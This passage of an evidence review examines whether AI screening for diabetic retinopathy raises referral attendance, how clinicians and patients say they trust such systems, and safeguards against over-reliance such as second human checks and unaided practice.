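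AI programmes often remove several obstacles to attendance. Patients hear their results sooner, and many programmes add counselling, a phone call or reminders, which can raise attendance even without AI. *Rapid trial design that listens to left-behind groups increases attendance* (2026), from the International Centre for Eye Health in London, describes a Kenyan trial of better counselling and text reminders.

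Attendance studies also can't detect patients who rely too much on a false all-clear, because patients the AI clears have no appointment to attend.

### An average of two different results

*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) combined six studies from four countries. Referred patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend after AI screening as under the usual arrangements (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). Attendance was 23.9 percentage points higher after AI screening (12.8 to 35.1).

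Attendance was higher with AI in all six studies, but by very different amounts. The I² statistic, which estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance, was 91.9%. The table gives the ratio of the two attendance rates in each study.

| Study | Attended with AI | Attended in comparison group | Ratio | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore, young people (2024) | 64.0% of 25 | 21.7% of 83 | 3.0 | Everyone referred without screening |
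| St Louis (2021) | 55.4% of 92 | 18.7% of 974 | 3.0 | Everyone referred without screening, earlier period |
| Stanford (2023) | 35.5% of 279 | 12.0% of 117 | 3.0 | Remote human grading, earlier period |
| China (2024) | 77.8% of 144 | 58.4% of 154 | 1.3 | Human grading, earlier weeks |
| Rwanda (2022) | 51.5% of 136 | 39.6% of 139 | 1.3 | Result delayed for human grading |
| Thailand (2025) | 89.1% of 129 | 70.9% of 175 | 1.3 | Human grading, alternate weeks |

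AI roughly tripled attendance in three studies and raised it by about 30% in three others. No study's result was close to the average of 1.89, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular clinic.

Leigh and colleagues note that the gains were largest where few patients had attended before. This is partly because high attendance in the comparison group limits how large the ratio can be. In Thailand, where 70.9% of that group attended, even perfect attendance with AI would have given a ratio of only 1.4. But the three studies with the largest ratios also made the least even comparisons. Two compared patients whom the AI had referred with patients whom staff had referred without screening them first, and the third counted visits to only one eye institute. AI may increase attendance more where it is poor, or uneven comparisons may exaggerate its effect. Six studies are too few to distinguish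 between these explanations, and the reviewers rate the evidence as low-certainty.

They also write that one additional patient completed a referral for about every four patients "screened", but the 23.9-point gain is a share of patients referred, a much smaller group. If 10% of the people screened have referable disease, an AI as accurate as the one in the 2018 American trial would refer 171 of every 1,000. A gain of 23.9 points would then produce about 41 extra attendances, or one for every 24 people screened. Only about half of those 41 people would have referable disease.

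An earlier meta-analysis, *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025), reported an odds ratio of 2.75 for adults. Odds ratios exaggerate differences when attendance is common, so this does not mean that adults were 2.75 times as likely to attend. In the Rwandan study, for example, the odds ratio was 1.62 but the ratio of attendance rates was 1.30.

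### A faster result in Rwanda

The Rwandan trial, RAIDERS, had the cleanest comparison of the six. Between March and July 2021, researchers at four clinics used AI to screen 823 adults with diabetes. The AI flagged 275 of them (33.4%), and the researchers randomised only these patients. One group received the AI result immediately, with a colour-coded report. The other received their results three to five days later, by text message and phone call, after human graders had read the photographs.

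The AI had flagged everyone in the trial, so its selection of patients affected both groups equally. This avoids comparing people who have just had a positive result with people whom staff referred without screening them first.

Among patients who got an immediate result, 70 of 136 (51.5%) attended, compared with 55 of 139 (39.6%) in the other group. That is a difference of 11.9 percentage points, or about one extra attendance for every eight patients referred. The difference was only just statistically significant (P = 0.048). The 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts runs from roughly zero to 24 points, so the effect of an immediate result may be large or negligible.

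The delay did not leave the second group with less time to attend. The trial counted visits within 30 days of the patient hearing about the referral, so each group had the same period. (The review's table lists the follow-up as 12 months.)

Several things changed along with the timing of the result in this trial, although Leigh and colleagues regard it as isolating the effect of timing. Fierce Biotech reported that staff could use the immediate result to counsel patients and show them pictures of their own retinas while they were still in the clinic. Some patients could see an ophthalmologist the same day, which saved a second journey. Patients who heard by phone had none of these advantages. The human graders may also have affected attendance, since patients had less reason to go if a grader disagreed with the AI and passed on that verdict.

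Patients who got an immediate result were also acting on an AI reading, while the others waited for a person to read the photograph. The immediate group still attended more, so any distrust of AI was too weak to cancel the benefits of a fast result. Trust in AI could even have contributed to the gain. Orbis, the eye charity that supplied the AI, reports that over 63% of patients in a related Rwandan study preferred AI to human graders. The trial can't show how much of the 11.9-point gain came from speed, convenience or trust.

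Being male and living in a rural area mattered about as much as getting an immediate result. After statistical adjustment, an immediate result multiplied the odds of attending by 1.74, compared with 2.07 for being male and 1.79 for living in a rural area. The rural result is surprising if distance is the main obstacle to attending. Almost half of the patients who got an immediate result (66 of 136) still did not attend within the 30 days.

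### Who was referred in the American trial

The other randomised trial, ACCESS, found a much larger difference, but its two groups received different kinds of referral. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomised 164 people with diabetes, aged 8 to 21, at two clinics in Baltimore. In the AI group, 81 participants had an autonomous AI exam during their diabetes appointment. Staff referred only the 25 whose result was "disease present", and 16 of them (64%) saw an eye care provider within six months. In the control group, staff referred all 83 participants for a routine eye exam, and 18 (22%) went. (The trial's main analysis used 82 because one control participant had accidentally joined another eye screening study.)

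Someone just told they have signs of eye disease has a stronger reason to attend an eye exam than someone who is due for a check. That difference could explain most of the 42-point gap, and a trained person reading the photographs on the spot might have produced the same gap. Education is a less likely explanation, because participants with a positive AI result received scripted education and the control group received scripted advice and a printed guide to getting an eye exam.

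Randomisation doesn't solve this problem because the 25 participants with a positive result are a subgroup that the AI selected after all 164 had been randomised. Across the full groups, 16 of 81 AI participants (20%) made an eye visit after a positive result, and 18 of 83 control participants (22%) made a routine visit. The AI pathway therefore produced no more of these specialist visits, but it directed them to people with a positive result. None of the 18 control participants who went had diabetic eye disease.

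That is an advantage for a service with few appointments, but many of the positive results were probably wrong. Compared with a retina specialist's review of the images, the AI had an estimated sensitivity of 100% and specificity of 78.9%. With 25 positive results among 81 people, those percentages imply 10 people with disease and 15 false positives. A visit after a false positive counts as a success in referral uptake, just like a visit by someone who needs treatment. Patients with false positives were right to attend because they couldn't have known the result was wrong, but high uptake can't show that patients' trust is calibrated.

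The trial's main result was that 100% of the AI group completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of the control group. The AI exam itself counted as completion, so this shows how much easier it is to have an exam during an existing appointment than to arrange another. It provides little evidence of whether patients act on a result. Several of the researchers, including the founder of the company that makes the AI, also worked on the Johns Hopkins attendance study of 2026.

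### Before-and-after comparisons and reminders

The St Louis study resembled ACCESS but was not randomised. It compared 92 patients, whom the AI had flagged or whose images it could not grade, with 974 earlier patients whom the clinic had referred routinely. Staff phoned the AI group within two weeks to arrange an appointment. Attendance in that group rose from 32.6% at three months to 55.4% at 12 months, so the length of follow-up alone can greatly change the reported rate. Among the earlier patients, 18.7% attended, and the phone call may explain part of the difference between the groups.

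*Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program* found that attendance at Stanford's own eye institute was about three times as high with AI alone as with the two-step process, in which specialists confirmed the AI's positive results. Attendance was almost the same with the two-step process (11.7%) as with human grading (12.0%). Patients received the AI-only result within 48 hours, while the other two arrangements took up to seven days. This suggests that speed mattered more than human confirmation, since the two-step process had lower attendance than AI alone despite the confirmation, and about the same attendance as the equally slow human grading.

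However, 69.2% of the patients referred by AI saw an ophthalmologist within 90 days, at the institute or elsewhere, about twice the share who went to the institute. Patients in the other two arrangements may also have gone elsewhere, so 12.0% may understate their total attendance. About 70% of the patients who followed up chose the location because of their primary care doctor's referral. If those doctors began sending more people to the institute after the AI arrived, its attendance would have risen even if patients behaved as before.

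Timing is another problem. The programme began in September 2019 and, according to Leigh and colleagues, used human grading for its first 18 months and AI later. The human-grading period would have included the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people avoided hospitals.

The Chinese study compared six weeks of human grading with the next six weeks of AI screening, and counted only visits made within two weeks. The AI, DeepDR-LLM, also gave patients a report with personal advice on treating their diabetes, so the rise from 58.4% to 77.8% could reflect the advice as much as the eye result. This study at least compared two screened groups, over periods that were close together.

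In Thailand, the clinic alternated between AI and nurse-led grading from week to week, so a gradual change over time is unlikely to explain the difference in attendance. But the AI platform also sent patients an automatic text message several days before their appointment, which may have affected attendance. The programme counted ungradable images as referable, and 58.3% of images were ungradable. Many patients may therefore have been referred under this rule, without an AI finding to trust or distrust, and their attendance would reflect their response to the rule.

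The review gives two attendance figures for the Thai comparison group, 70.9% in its table and 77.3% in its text, and reports no significant difference from the AI group in the text (P = 0.158). The original study is *Transforming Non-Digital, Clinical Workflows to Detect and Track Vision-Threatening Diabetic Retinopathy* (Chotcomwongse, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2025). The 70.9% figure corresponds to 124 of 175 patients, but no whole number of patients out of 175 gives 77.3%. Neither figure would give a P value as high as 0.158 in groups of 129 and 175, so the 77.3% figure and the P value probably describe a smaller set of patients. The pooled difference of 23.9 percentage points fits the 70.9% figure, and using 77.3% instead would reduce it by only about a point.

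### Who came to the eye clinic at Johns Hopkins

A larger study, *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), seems at first to measure attendance directly. It analysed 3,745 adults with diabetes whom Johns Hopkins primary care clinics had referred to the Wilmer Eye Institute. Doctors had referred 3,352 of them, and the other 393 had been referred after AI screening gave a positive result or could not grade the image.

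The study gives no attendance rate for either group. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026) says all 3,745 patients visited the institute between August 2020 and September 2022. The study's preprint, *Autonomous AI for diabetic eye disease at primary care improves ophthalmic access*, also reports both groups' vision on arrival. If the data include only people who attended, they can show who came by each route but not how many people stayed away.

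The two groups of patients differed in several ways.

| Share of patients | Referred by AI | Referred by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 64.9% | 44.4% |
| High blood pressure | 89.6% | 82.6% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 26.2% | 20.9% |
| Covered by Medicaid | 0.8% | 0.6% |

Johns Hopkins Medicine presents the first row as evidence that African American patients were more likely to receive a referral with AI, but those percentages can't show this. The same gap would appear if the clinics with AI already served more African American patients, even if all patients at all clinics were equally likely to get a referral and attend.

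Leong and colleagues tried to correct for such differences by weighting patients according to their social and medical characteristics. The association with African American patients remained (P = 0.02), but they call the analysis exploratory and advise caution. Johns Hopkins Medicine reports that patients who came through AI were 15% more likely to be African American, but the unadjusted percentages work out to 46%. If the 15% is the weighted result, differences between the patients and clinics accounted for most of the original gap.

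The Medicaid comparison is weak because only three of the 393 patients (0.8%) had Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The study therefore can't show whether AI helps or hinders this group. In ACCESS, participants who did not attend after a positive result were more likely to be Black and to have Medicaid, but there were only nine of them and the differences were not statistically significant.

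Patients referred by AI and patients referred by doctors arrived with equally good vision, typically 20/25 in the worse eye. This fits the hope that AI reaches patients before they lose sight, but it doesn't show an advantage over referral by doctors.

*The Ophthalmologist* treated the study as evidence of higher attendance after AI screening, but noted that a retrospective study in one health system can't establish cause. T.Y. Alvin Liu, who led the study, suggested that immediate results leave patients "more convinced they need care". That may be true, but the study did not measure what patients believed.

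An earlier Johns Hopkins study, *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* (2024), gives better evidence that AI can narrow differences in testing. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of patients who had an annual eye test rose by 7.6 percentage points more at clinics that adopted AI than at those that did not. Among Black patients, the share rose by 12.2 points at the AI clinics and fell by 0.6 points at the others. But as in ACCESS, the AI exam counted as the test, so these figures do not show whether more Black patients reached a specialist after a positive result.

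### Separating trust from the rest of the pathway

These studies give a clinic good reason to tell patients the result quickly, book the appointment for them and remind them about it. None of these steps requires patients to trust AI more. Quick results don't necessarily require AI either, because, as Leigh and colleagues note, a person could grade the photographs on site or over a live video link. AI makes quick results easier to provide where graders are scarce.

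The protocol *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (2024) describes a planned trial that will randomise 2,364 people to an immediate AI result with counselling or to a phone call after human grading, typically two to four weeks later. The trial will measure attendance among people who truly have referable disease, an important improvement on existing trials because visits after false positives won't inflate the result. But it will again compare a fast AI reading with a slow human one, so a difference in attendance could come from either the speed or the reader.

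To isolate the effect of trust, researchers would need to vary only what patients hear about who read the photograph. An AI and a trained grader could both read each photograph within minutes. The researchers would enrol only patients whom both would refer, then randomly tell half that software had found signs of disease and half that a trained grader had. Both statements would be true. The same staff member would give the news in otherwise identical words, with the same appointment offer and reminders.

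The trial could also randomise patients to hear their results immediately or five days later, in person either way. This would give four groups: AI now, AI later, grader now and grader later. The researchers could then estimate the effects of speed and of the named reader separately, and see whether a delay matters more when the named reader is an AI. Leigh and colleagues recommend factorial trials like this, but propose varying the AI, the speed and the added support rather than what patients hear about the reader.

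The trial would need nearly 800 referred patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% attendance. If the AI flagged a third of the people screened, as in Rwanda, the trial would have to screen more than 2,400 people, since the grader would also have to agree. Trust alone could quite plausibly produce a smaller difference, which would require a much larger trial.

Even this trial would measure only how much patients trust AI, not whether they trust it more when it is more likely to be right. Patients can't tell a true positive from a false one by looking at the photograph, so staff could give some of them the probability that the result is right, such as about 50% in a low-risk clinic or 80% in a high-risk one. Researchers could then see whether attendance rises with that probability, and whether being told it is only 50% leads people who need treatment to stay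 at home.

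## What clinicians and patients say they trust, and the safeguards they want

Researchers can't tell from attendance whether patients trust an AI result, so they have also asked patients directly and asked clinicians similar questions. Many respondents had never used the kind of AI in question and answered from a short description of what it might do. Answers from people who had worked with a system or had just had an AI eye exam are better evidence about real AI, but only about the particular system and clinic.

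### Clinicians imagining AI

Constantin, Atkinson and colleagues interviewed 18 Scottish optometrists and five ophthalmologists between March and August 2021 for *Optometrists' Perspectives Regarding Artificial Intelligence Aids and Contributing Retinal Images* (2023). They recruited some participants through a project that collects retinal images for AI research, so the group may have been unusually keen on AI.

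All 18 optometrists welcomed AI advice, provided they kept ultimate responsibility for decisions, and ten felt strongly about this. One said a decision should rest on "all your observations not just what the technology is telling you". This concern is reasonable because an optometrist usually knows the patient's symptoms and history, while the AI may have only an image. Missing context probably explains some of Octane's unnecessary referrals in HERMES.

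Some of the optometrists also feared that the image archive would expose them to litigation. They worried that other people would go through their records, and one expected to be judged by someone who lacked the full clinical picture. Constantin and colleagues call this a misconception, because the archive's privacy protection rules out such scrutiny. Since the fear was about the archive, the interviews are not evidence that optometrists fear being sued for following AI advice. A system that stored its advice could still create a similar fear, because a reviewer could find every recommendation the optometrist had overruled.

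*What are the perceptions and concerns of people living with diabetes* (Willis, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger English survey of 262 diabetic eye screening staff and 1,577 people with diabetes, conducted between September and December 2023. Among staff whom local programmes invited directly, 71.4% responded. Another 125 responded through a professional association. The questionnaire described AI as an aid for sorting images, not a full replacement for human graders.

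Among staff, 71% thought AI could partly replace human grading, but the same share disagreed that AI could replace it entirely. Fewer than 45% expected AI to reduce grading errors. Most (62%) agreed that not understanding how AI works was a barrier to accepting it. Some 76% were worried about regulation, and about two-thirds were concerned that managers would benchmark their performance against AI.

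Among staff, graders were generally more positive about AI than managers and clinical leads, and people with more than ten years in the programme were less positive than newer colleagues. On a scale from −2 to +2, Asian staff scored 0.53 points lower than white staff on trust and 0.64 lower on data security, after adjustment for age, role and other characteristics. Only 36 respondents were Asian, so the size of these gaps is uncertain.

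### Clinicians who had tried a system

In *Designing for Trust*, a thesis at the University of Waterloo in Canada, Karim (2025) analysed interviews with 19 optometrists who had used a mock glaucoma screening system. They worked through two real patients' cases, each with three visits. One version of the system used only fundus photographs, and the other also used OCT scans, visual field tests and the patient's medical history.

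Karim identified eleven influences on trust. Several were about opacity, because optometrists wanted to know how the system weighted each risk factor, what it had left out and how good its training data were. Others were about context, such as whether the system had complete information and could show changes over time. Optometrists also trusted the system more when it agreed with them, which is risky because they will trust it more even when both are wrong.

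A companion thesis, *Understanding Human Decision Variability and the Effects of AI System Data Modality*, compared the two versions. Trust and acceptance were significantly higher when the system used several tests (P < 0.01), and the optometrists' decisions were also better. This supports their complaint about missing context, but the comparison used only two patients, so the result may not generalize. If the optometrists could see the extra tests themselves, they might have made better decisions even without AI. The higher trust was justified only if the extra tests improved the system's advice.

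For *If I Had All the Time in the World*, Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven ophthalmologists at Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark and observed three of them for about four hours each. Doctors there had used a commercial system in their daily work. It outlines bleeding and small bulges in blood vessels on fundus photographs and marks each photograph green, yellow or red by the number of lesions it finds.

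Four of the seven used the system regularly, while three found it too basic. They had seen it mark harmless pigment as disease and miss real lesions. One recalled a photograph that was marked green even though it showed a large tumour, which the system was not designed to detect. Two doctors wanted the AI to use the patient's medical record as well.

Some also worried that optometrists who used the same system would be falsely reassured by a green result. They did not express this worry about themselves, although they too spent less time on photographs marked green.

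### Patients imagining AI

The response rate was much lower in the patients' half of the English survey, for which two London programmes sent 32,083 text messages and 4.8% of recipients responded. The questionnaire was online and in English, so Willis and colleagues suspect that respondents were more comfortable with technology, and more positive about AI, than patients in general.

Even so, only 56% said they would trust an AI-assisted result, though just 9% said they would not. Most (81%) wanted professionals to remain responsible for the final result, and over 70% were concerned about who would be responsible for AI errors. About as many patients as staff (59%) said that not understanding AI was a barrier. But more patients than staff (58% compared with 32%) thought AI would work equally well across ages and ethnic groups.

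Many respondents were unsure who read their photographs. The survey was about introducing AI in future, but about 12% believed it was already involved, and 28% did not know.

Women scored 0.15 to 0.19 points lower than men on every theme, on the same scale from −2 to +2. Black and Asian patients were more concerned than white patients about data security and about how AI would change the screening appointment. On the appointment theme, Black patients scored 0.35 points lower than white patients, and Asian patients scored 0.26 points lower. But Black patients were no less trusting of AI, and Asian patients were slightly more trusting (by 0.12 points). Reassuring these patients about accuracy would therefore not address their concerns.

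Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, made people choose between desirable features, because respondents can agree that a safeguard matters without giving anything up. They recruited in May and June 2024 through the Macular Society's newsletter, which has 82,000 subscribers. Of the 374 people who began the survey, 181 (48%) completed it. The survey asked about deciding whether a patient needed more treatment, not whether to refer them.

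Participants ranked 13 imaginary services that differed in error rate, speed, who read the scan first and whether anyone checked the result. The researchers then calculated how much each feature affected the rankings. A higher score means a more attractive option.

| Feature | Average score for each option | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5%: 0.86; 10%: 0.07; 20%: −0.93 | 34.4% |
| Second reader | Human: 0.90; AI: 0.74; none: −1.65 | 33.6% |
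| Time to result | One day: 0.20; two days: 0.10; four days: −0.30 | 21.1% |
| First reader | Human: 0.01; AI: −0.01 | 10.9% |

The scores can be added to compare services. A service with a 20% error rate and a human check scores −0.03 on those two features (−0.93 + 0.90), while one with a 5% error rate and no check scores −0.79. Participants would on average have preferred the service with the human check, even though its error rate was four times as high. This makes sense if they thought the error rate was measured before the check and assumed the checker would catch most mistakes.

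Who read the scan first made almost no difference on average, but individual participants may have had strong preferences that cancelled out. The feature's importance was 10.9%, and it would have been close to zero if everyone had been indifferent. Some participants probably preferred a human and others an AI, though inconsistent rankings could have produced the same result. In written comments, a consistent minority said that humans should make decisions about humans.

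Clinton and colleagues also report that people who said they knew most about AI trusted it least. The evidence is weak because the study tested five personal characteristics against 11 scores, and only five of those 55 tests were significant, when about three would be by chance alone. Greater knowledge of AI was linked to placing less value on an AI checker, but not to disliking AI as the first reader.

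Attitudes also depend on whether the AI would assist with a decision or make it. In *Inherited retinal disease pathway in the UK* (2025), 90% of 242 respondents agreed that an AI tool would help with diagnosis. By contrast, *Artificial intelligence in clinical care* (2026) reports that retina specialists and patients were equally uncomfortable with AI deciding on treatment.

### Patients who had just had an AI exam

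Rustam, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, surveyed 100 people with diabetes at Johns Hopkins eye clinics between August 2024 and April 2025. Each had just had their eyes photographed with a handheld camera running AEYE-DS, an autonomous AI system. The article gives no response rate. The camera's makers supplied it free, and one of the researchers has received personal fees from one of the makers.

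The table compares their answers with those of the English patients. The questions were similar but not identical.

| | English survey, mostly imagined AI | Johns Hopkins survey, after an AI exam |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable with AI in the eye exam | 67% | 76% |
| Prefer human-led screening even if results take longer | 44% | 64% |
| Trust in the result | 56% would trust an AI-assisted result | 51% would trust AI as much as a trained professional |
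| Responsibility | 81% say professionals should remain responsible | 94% believe doctors always will |

Almost all the Johns Hopkins patients (92%) were satisfied with the AI screening, but only 31% thought it could replace a doctor's visit, and 83% said they would trust AI more if a doctor supervised it. Rustam and colleagues point out that this preference for a doctor's involvement conflicts with the purpose of autonomous AI.

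These patients were also at an eye clinic for a full examination, so a wrong AI result could do them little harm. Someone screened at a primary care practice might feel less comfortable with the AI, or might value it more because no eye doctor was available. Nobody asked the patients the same questions before the exam, so the survey can't show whether the experience changed their minds.

Trust varied more between ethnic groups here than in England. Five of 20 Black patients said they would trust AI as much as a professional, as did 14 of 31 white patients and 18 of 24 Hispanic patients. Hispanic patients were also the most likely to think AI could replace a doctor's visit (54%, against 23% of white and 15% of Black patients). The groups were small, and Rustam and colleagues did not test the differences statistically. They suggest that translation may partly explain the Hispanic patients'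 answers.

Among patients under 45, 94% believed that AI could improve accuracy, compared with 70% of those over 65. But the older group was at least as comfortable with AI in the exam (90% compared with 81%). The comfort figures are somewhat uncertain because the age groups' counts add up to 82 people, while the overall count is 76.

Wolf and colleagues found that 96% of young people in the ACCESS trial were also satisfied with their AI exam. In the AI group, 85% said they would choose the AI exam in future and 57% would choose an exam by an eye care provider, which means many would choose either.

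### Why stated trust predicts reliance poorly

The Aalborg doctors often behaved differently from the attitude they described. One who was critical of the AI said it wasn't good enough for him to ignore the photographs it marked green. He also said that "the colours do not matter, unless it's all green", and then he went through them quickly. Another of the three doctors who found the system too basic also sped up when every photograph was green. Overall, doctors normally spent about 15 seconds on each photograph, but about 5 seconds when all of a patient's photographs were green.

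The colours may have caused only part of the difference, because healthy eyes are usually quicker to read. To isolate the colours' effect, researchers would have to time doctors on the same photographs with and without the labels. Still, the doctors said that green labels made them go faster. On a questionnaire, the critic would have reported distrusting the AI, even though he looked less closely at the photographs where it was most likely to cause an omission error.

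Clinicians who are asked a general question about trust give an average opinion, but they decide whether to rely on the AI case by case, under time pressure. Many clinicians also can't tell how much the AI influences them. Three of the six doctors in the second part of the Aalborg study said that bias had little effect on their work.

Questionnaires are even worse at showing whether people rely on AI appropriately. In the glaucoma referral experiment by Gomez and colleagues, listing the main factors behind the AI's advice led optometrists to accept more wrong advice but left their stated trust almost unchanged. At Moorfields, overlays raised stated trust but lowered agreement with the AI's diagnosis.

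Patients' answers also depend on how researchers word the question. At Johns Hopkins, 61 of 100 patients preferred to get results sooner with AI, but 63 preferred human-led screening even if it took longer. At least 24 patients must have agreed with both statements, so either answer alone would have been a poor guide to which service they would choose.

Stated trust may better predict whether clinicians adopt a system at all. Complaints can also reveal faults that a developer could fix, such as the system in Aalborg marking harmless pigment as disease. The Thai nurses were frustrated by rejected images and by a referral rule that the researchers later changed.

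### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

If clinicians can't reliably notice the AI's influence, the software could hide its answer until they give their own. This is meant to counter anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. Bach and colleagues built a prototype that does this and showed it to six Aalborg ophthalmologists, five of whom had taken part in the interviews.

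The doctor first saw photographs without AI marks and entered a finding. If the doctor found disease, the software asked for a written reason before showing the AI's result. If the doctor found nothing but the AI had detected lesions, the software displayed them so the doctor could look again. If neither found anything, a short message confirmed that they agreed.

Three of the six thought the prototype would make diagnosis more accurate but slower. The other three doubted that their accuracy could improve. Four thought the most useful feature was the prompt to look again, although several felt that the AI would be checking their work. One sceptic compared this to a janitor lecturing an executive. One doctor said that "efficiency is king today", and nobody liked the extra time that written reasons would take.

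The time objection is serious. Each patient has ten photographs, so spending 5 seconds on each instead of 15 saves about 100 seconds when all are green. Hiding the colours could remove that saving, so Bach and colleagues suggest using such measures only periodically. If the software hid its labels for one in ten of these patients, it would add about 10 seconds per patient on average and give the hospital a regular sample of unaided readings. But doctors would still see the labels for the other nine and could still skim their photographs.

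The doctors only walked through the prototype, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. The best direct evidence that Bach and colleagues cite is an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues with 19 radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to agree with the AI than those who saw its answer from the start. They took no longer, but they found the AI less helpful.

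Lower agreement is an improvement only if radiologists mainly rejected wrong advice. In the ReVision study, ophthalmologists gave their own diagnosis first and then kept nearly half of the errors that the AI could have corrected. Answering first may therefore reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. The Aalborg prototype's prompt to look again might limit that increase, but it would also draw attention to the AI's false alarms.

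### A second human check

Patients want a second check more consistently than any other safeguard, and there is good evidence that a second check can reduce unnecessary referrals. At Stanford, specialists who re-read the AI's positive results removed nearly all the false positives. But patients who ask for a doctor to supervise AI probably also expect the doctor to catch disease the AI missed, which requires checking negative results too.

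Checking the patients the AI cleared would take much more work than checking those it flagged, and would correct fewer errors. At the 2018 American trial's accuracy and a 10% prevalence, 829 cleared patients would include 13 missed cases. A checker would have to read about 64 sets of photographs for each missed case, and might still overlook some. A checker who knew the AI had found nothing might skim the photographs, as the doctors in Aalborg did. Mixing cleared patients with flagged ones and hiding the AI's result would make the check more independent.

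Reading a random sample of cleared patients is cheaper, but it mainly shows how often the AI misses disease. A 10% sample would include only one or two of the 13 missed patients. Sampling would help a programme monitor its AI, but most patients would not get the personal check that many of them want.

Clinton and colleagues' participants valued an AI checker almost as much as a human one. A second AI could read every image without adding to staff workloads, but it would help only if it made different mistakes from the first.

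### Training

In the English survey, 73% of staff said they would need more training before their programme introduced AI, and everyone in the Scottish interviews agreed that education was necessary. Some training needs are very basic. One Aalborg doctor was unsure what determined any of the three colours, and another did not know what yellow meant. Explaining the labels and listing the diseases the system can't detect would take few resources and would address a known source of error.

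There is less evidence that general training prevents automation bias. Bach and colleagues cite a controlled trial in which medical students learned strategies for catching their own biases but made as many diagnostic errors as the control group. In the Pakistani trial, doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training still did worse when the AI's recommendations contained errors.

Practising with an AI that fails may work better than learning about failure in the abstract. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026) recommend such practice, modelled on pilot training. The group includes seven eye researchers and three flight safety specialists from Lufthansa. European pilots must spend 48 hours in simulators every three years, rehearsing rare emergencies. Clinicians could similarly work through cases in which the AI is wrong, then discuss when they should have overruled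 it. This would also give them feedback they seldom get in a clinic.

Ong and colleagues propose this but do not present a trial of it in eye care. They acknowledge that medicine differs from aviation, because patients vary more than aircraft and aviation has stronger central oversight. The practice cases would need a realistic mix of right and wrong advice. If the AI failed in half of them, clinicians might learn to distrust a system that is usually right.

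### Practice without AI, and loss of skill

Ong and colleagues also want clinicians to do a minimum amount of work without AI, just as pilots practise manual flying on suitable routine flights. They suggest occasional unannounced breaks from AI to test whether staff can still work safely without it. A safeguard that relies on clinicians to overrule the AI will fail if they can no longer read images well enough to recognise an error.

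Scottish optometrists had the same worry. Six feared that colleagues who relied on AI would fail to develop critical skills, and some also thought experienced clinicians could lose theirs. Regular unaided practice could help experienced staff keep their skills, but Ong and colleagues suggest that trainees may need to reach basic competence before using AI.

Their evidence for actual loss of skill comes from endoscopy, not eye care. They cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of endoscopists who regularly used AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. When the endoscopists worked without AI, their detection rate was 6.0 percentage points lower than before they began using it. The scoping review *Artificial intelligence in medicine* gives the rates as 28.4% before and 22.4% after, a relative fall of about a fifth. The Budzyń study was observational, so changes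 in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

Radiologists recalled more healthy patients after wrong AI prompts, which the review also lists as evidence of lost skill. That result shows over-reliance while the AI is present. To measure loss of skill, researchers must test clinicians without AI before and after a period of using it. None of the eye studies described here did that, so loss of skill in eye care is still only inferred from evidence in endoscopy and from clinicians' own fears.

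It is also unclear how well the endoscopy result would transfer to grading. An endoscopist has to steer the camera and search a moving picture, while a grader reads still photographs and can return to them. But AI could leave graders with much less practice, especially with healthy eyes. Under the model evaluated for England, assuming the same accuracy and prevalence as before, graders would read about 254 sets per 1,000, and roughly 35% of those sets would show referable disease, compared with 10% now.

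England is well placed to find out whether this matters because its screening programme already tests human graders regularly, which Ong and colleagues note is rare in medicine. If some local programmes adopted AI before others, researchers could compare how graders' unaided scores changed in each group. They would need to report missed disease and false alarms separately, because graders who saw mostly diseased eyes might get better at detecting retinopathy but worse at recognising a healthy retina.

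Ong and colleagues also suggest monitoring how often clinicians agree with the AI as a sign of over-reliance. But the agreement rate includes both correct and incorrect decisions. Having clinicians regularly read cases without the AI, and checking their readings against a reference standard, would show more directly whether they could still catch its mistakes.
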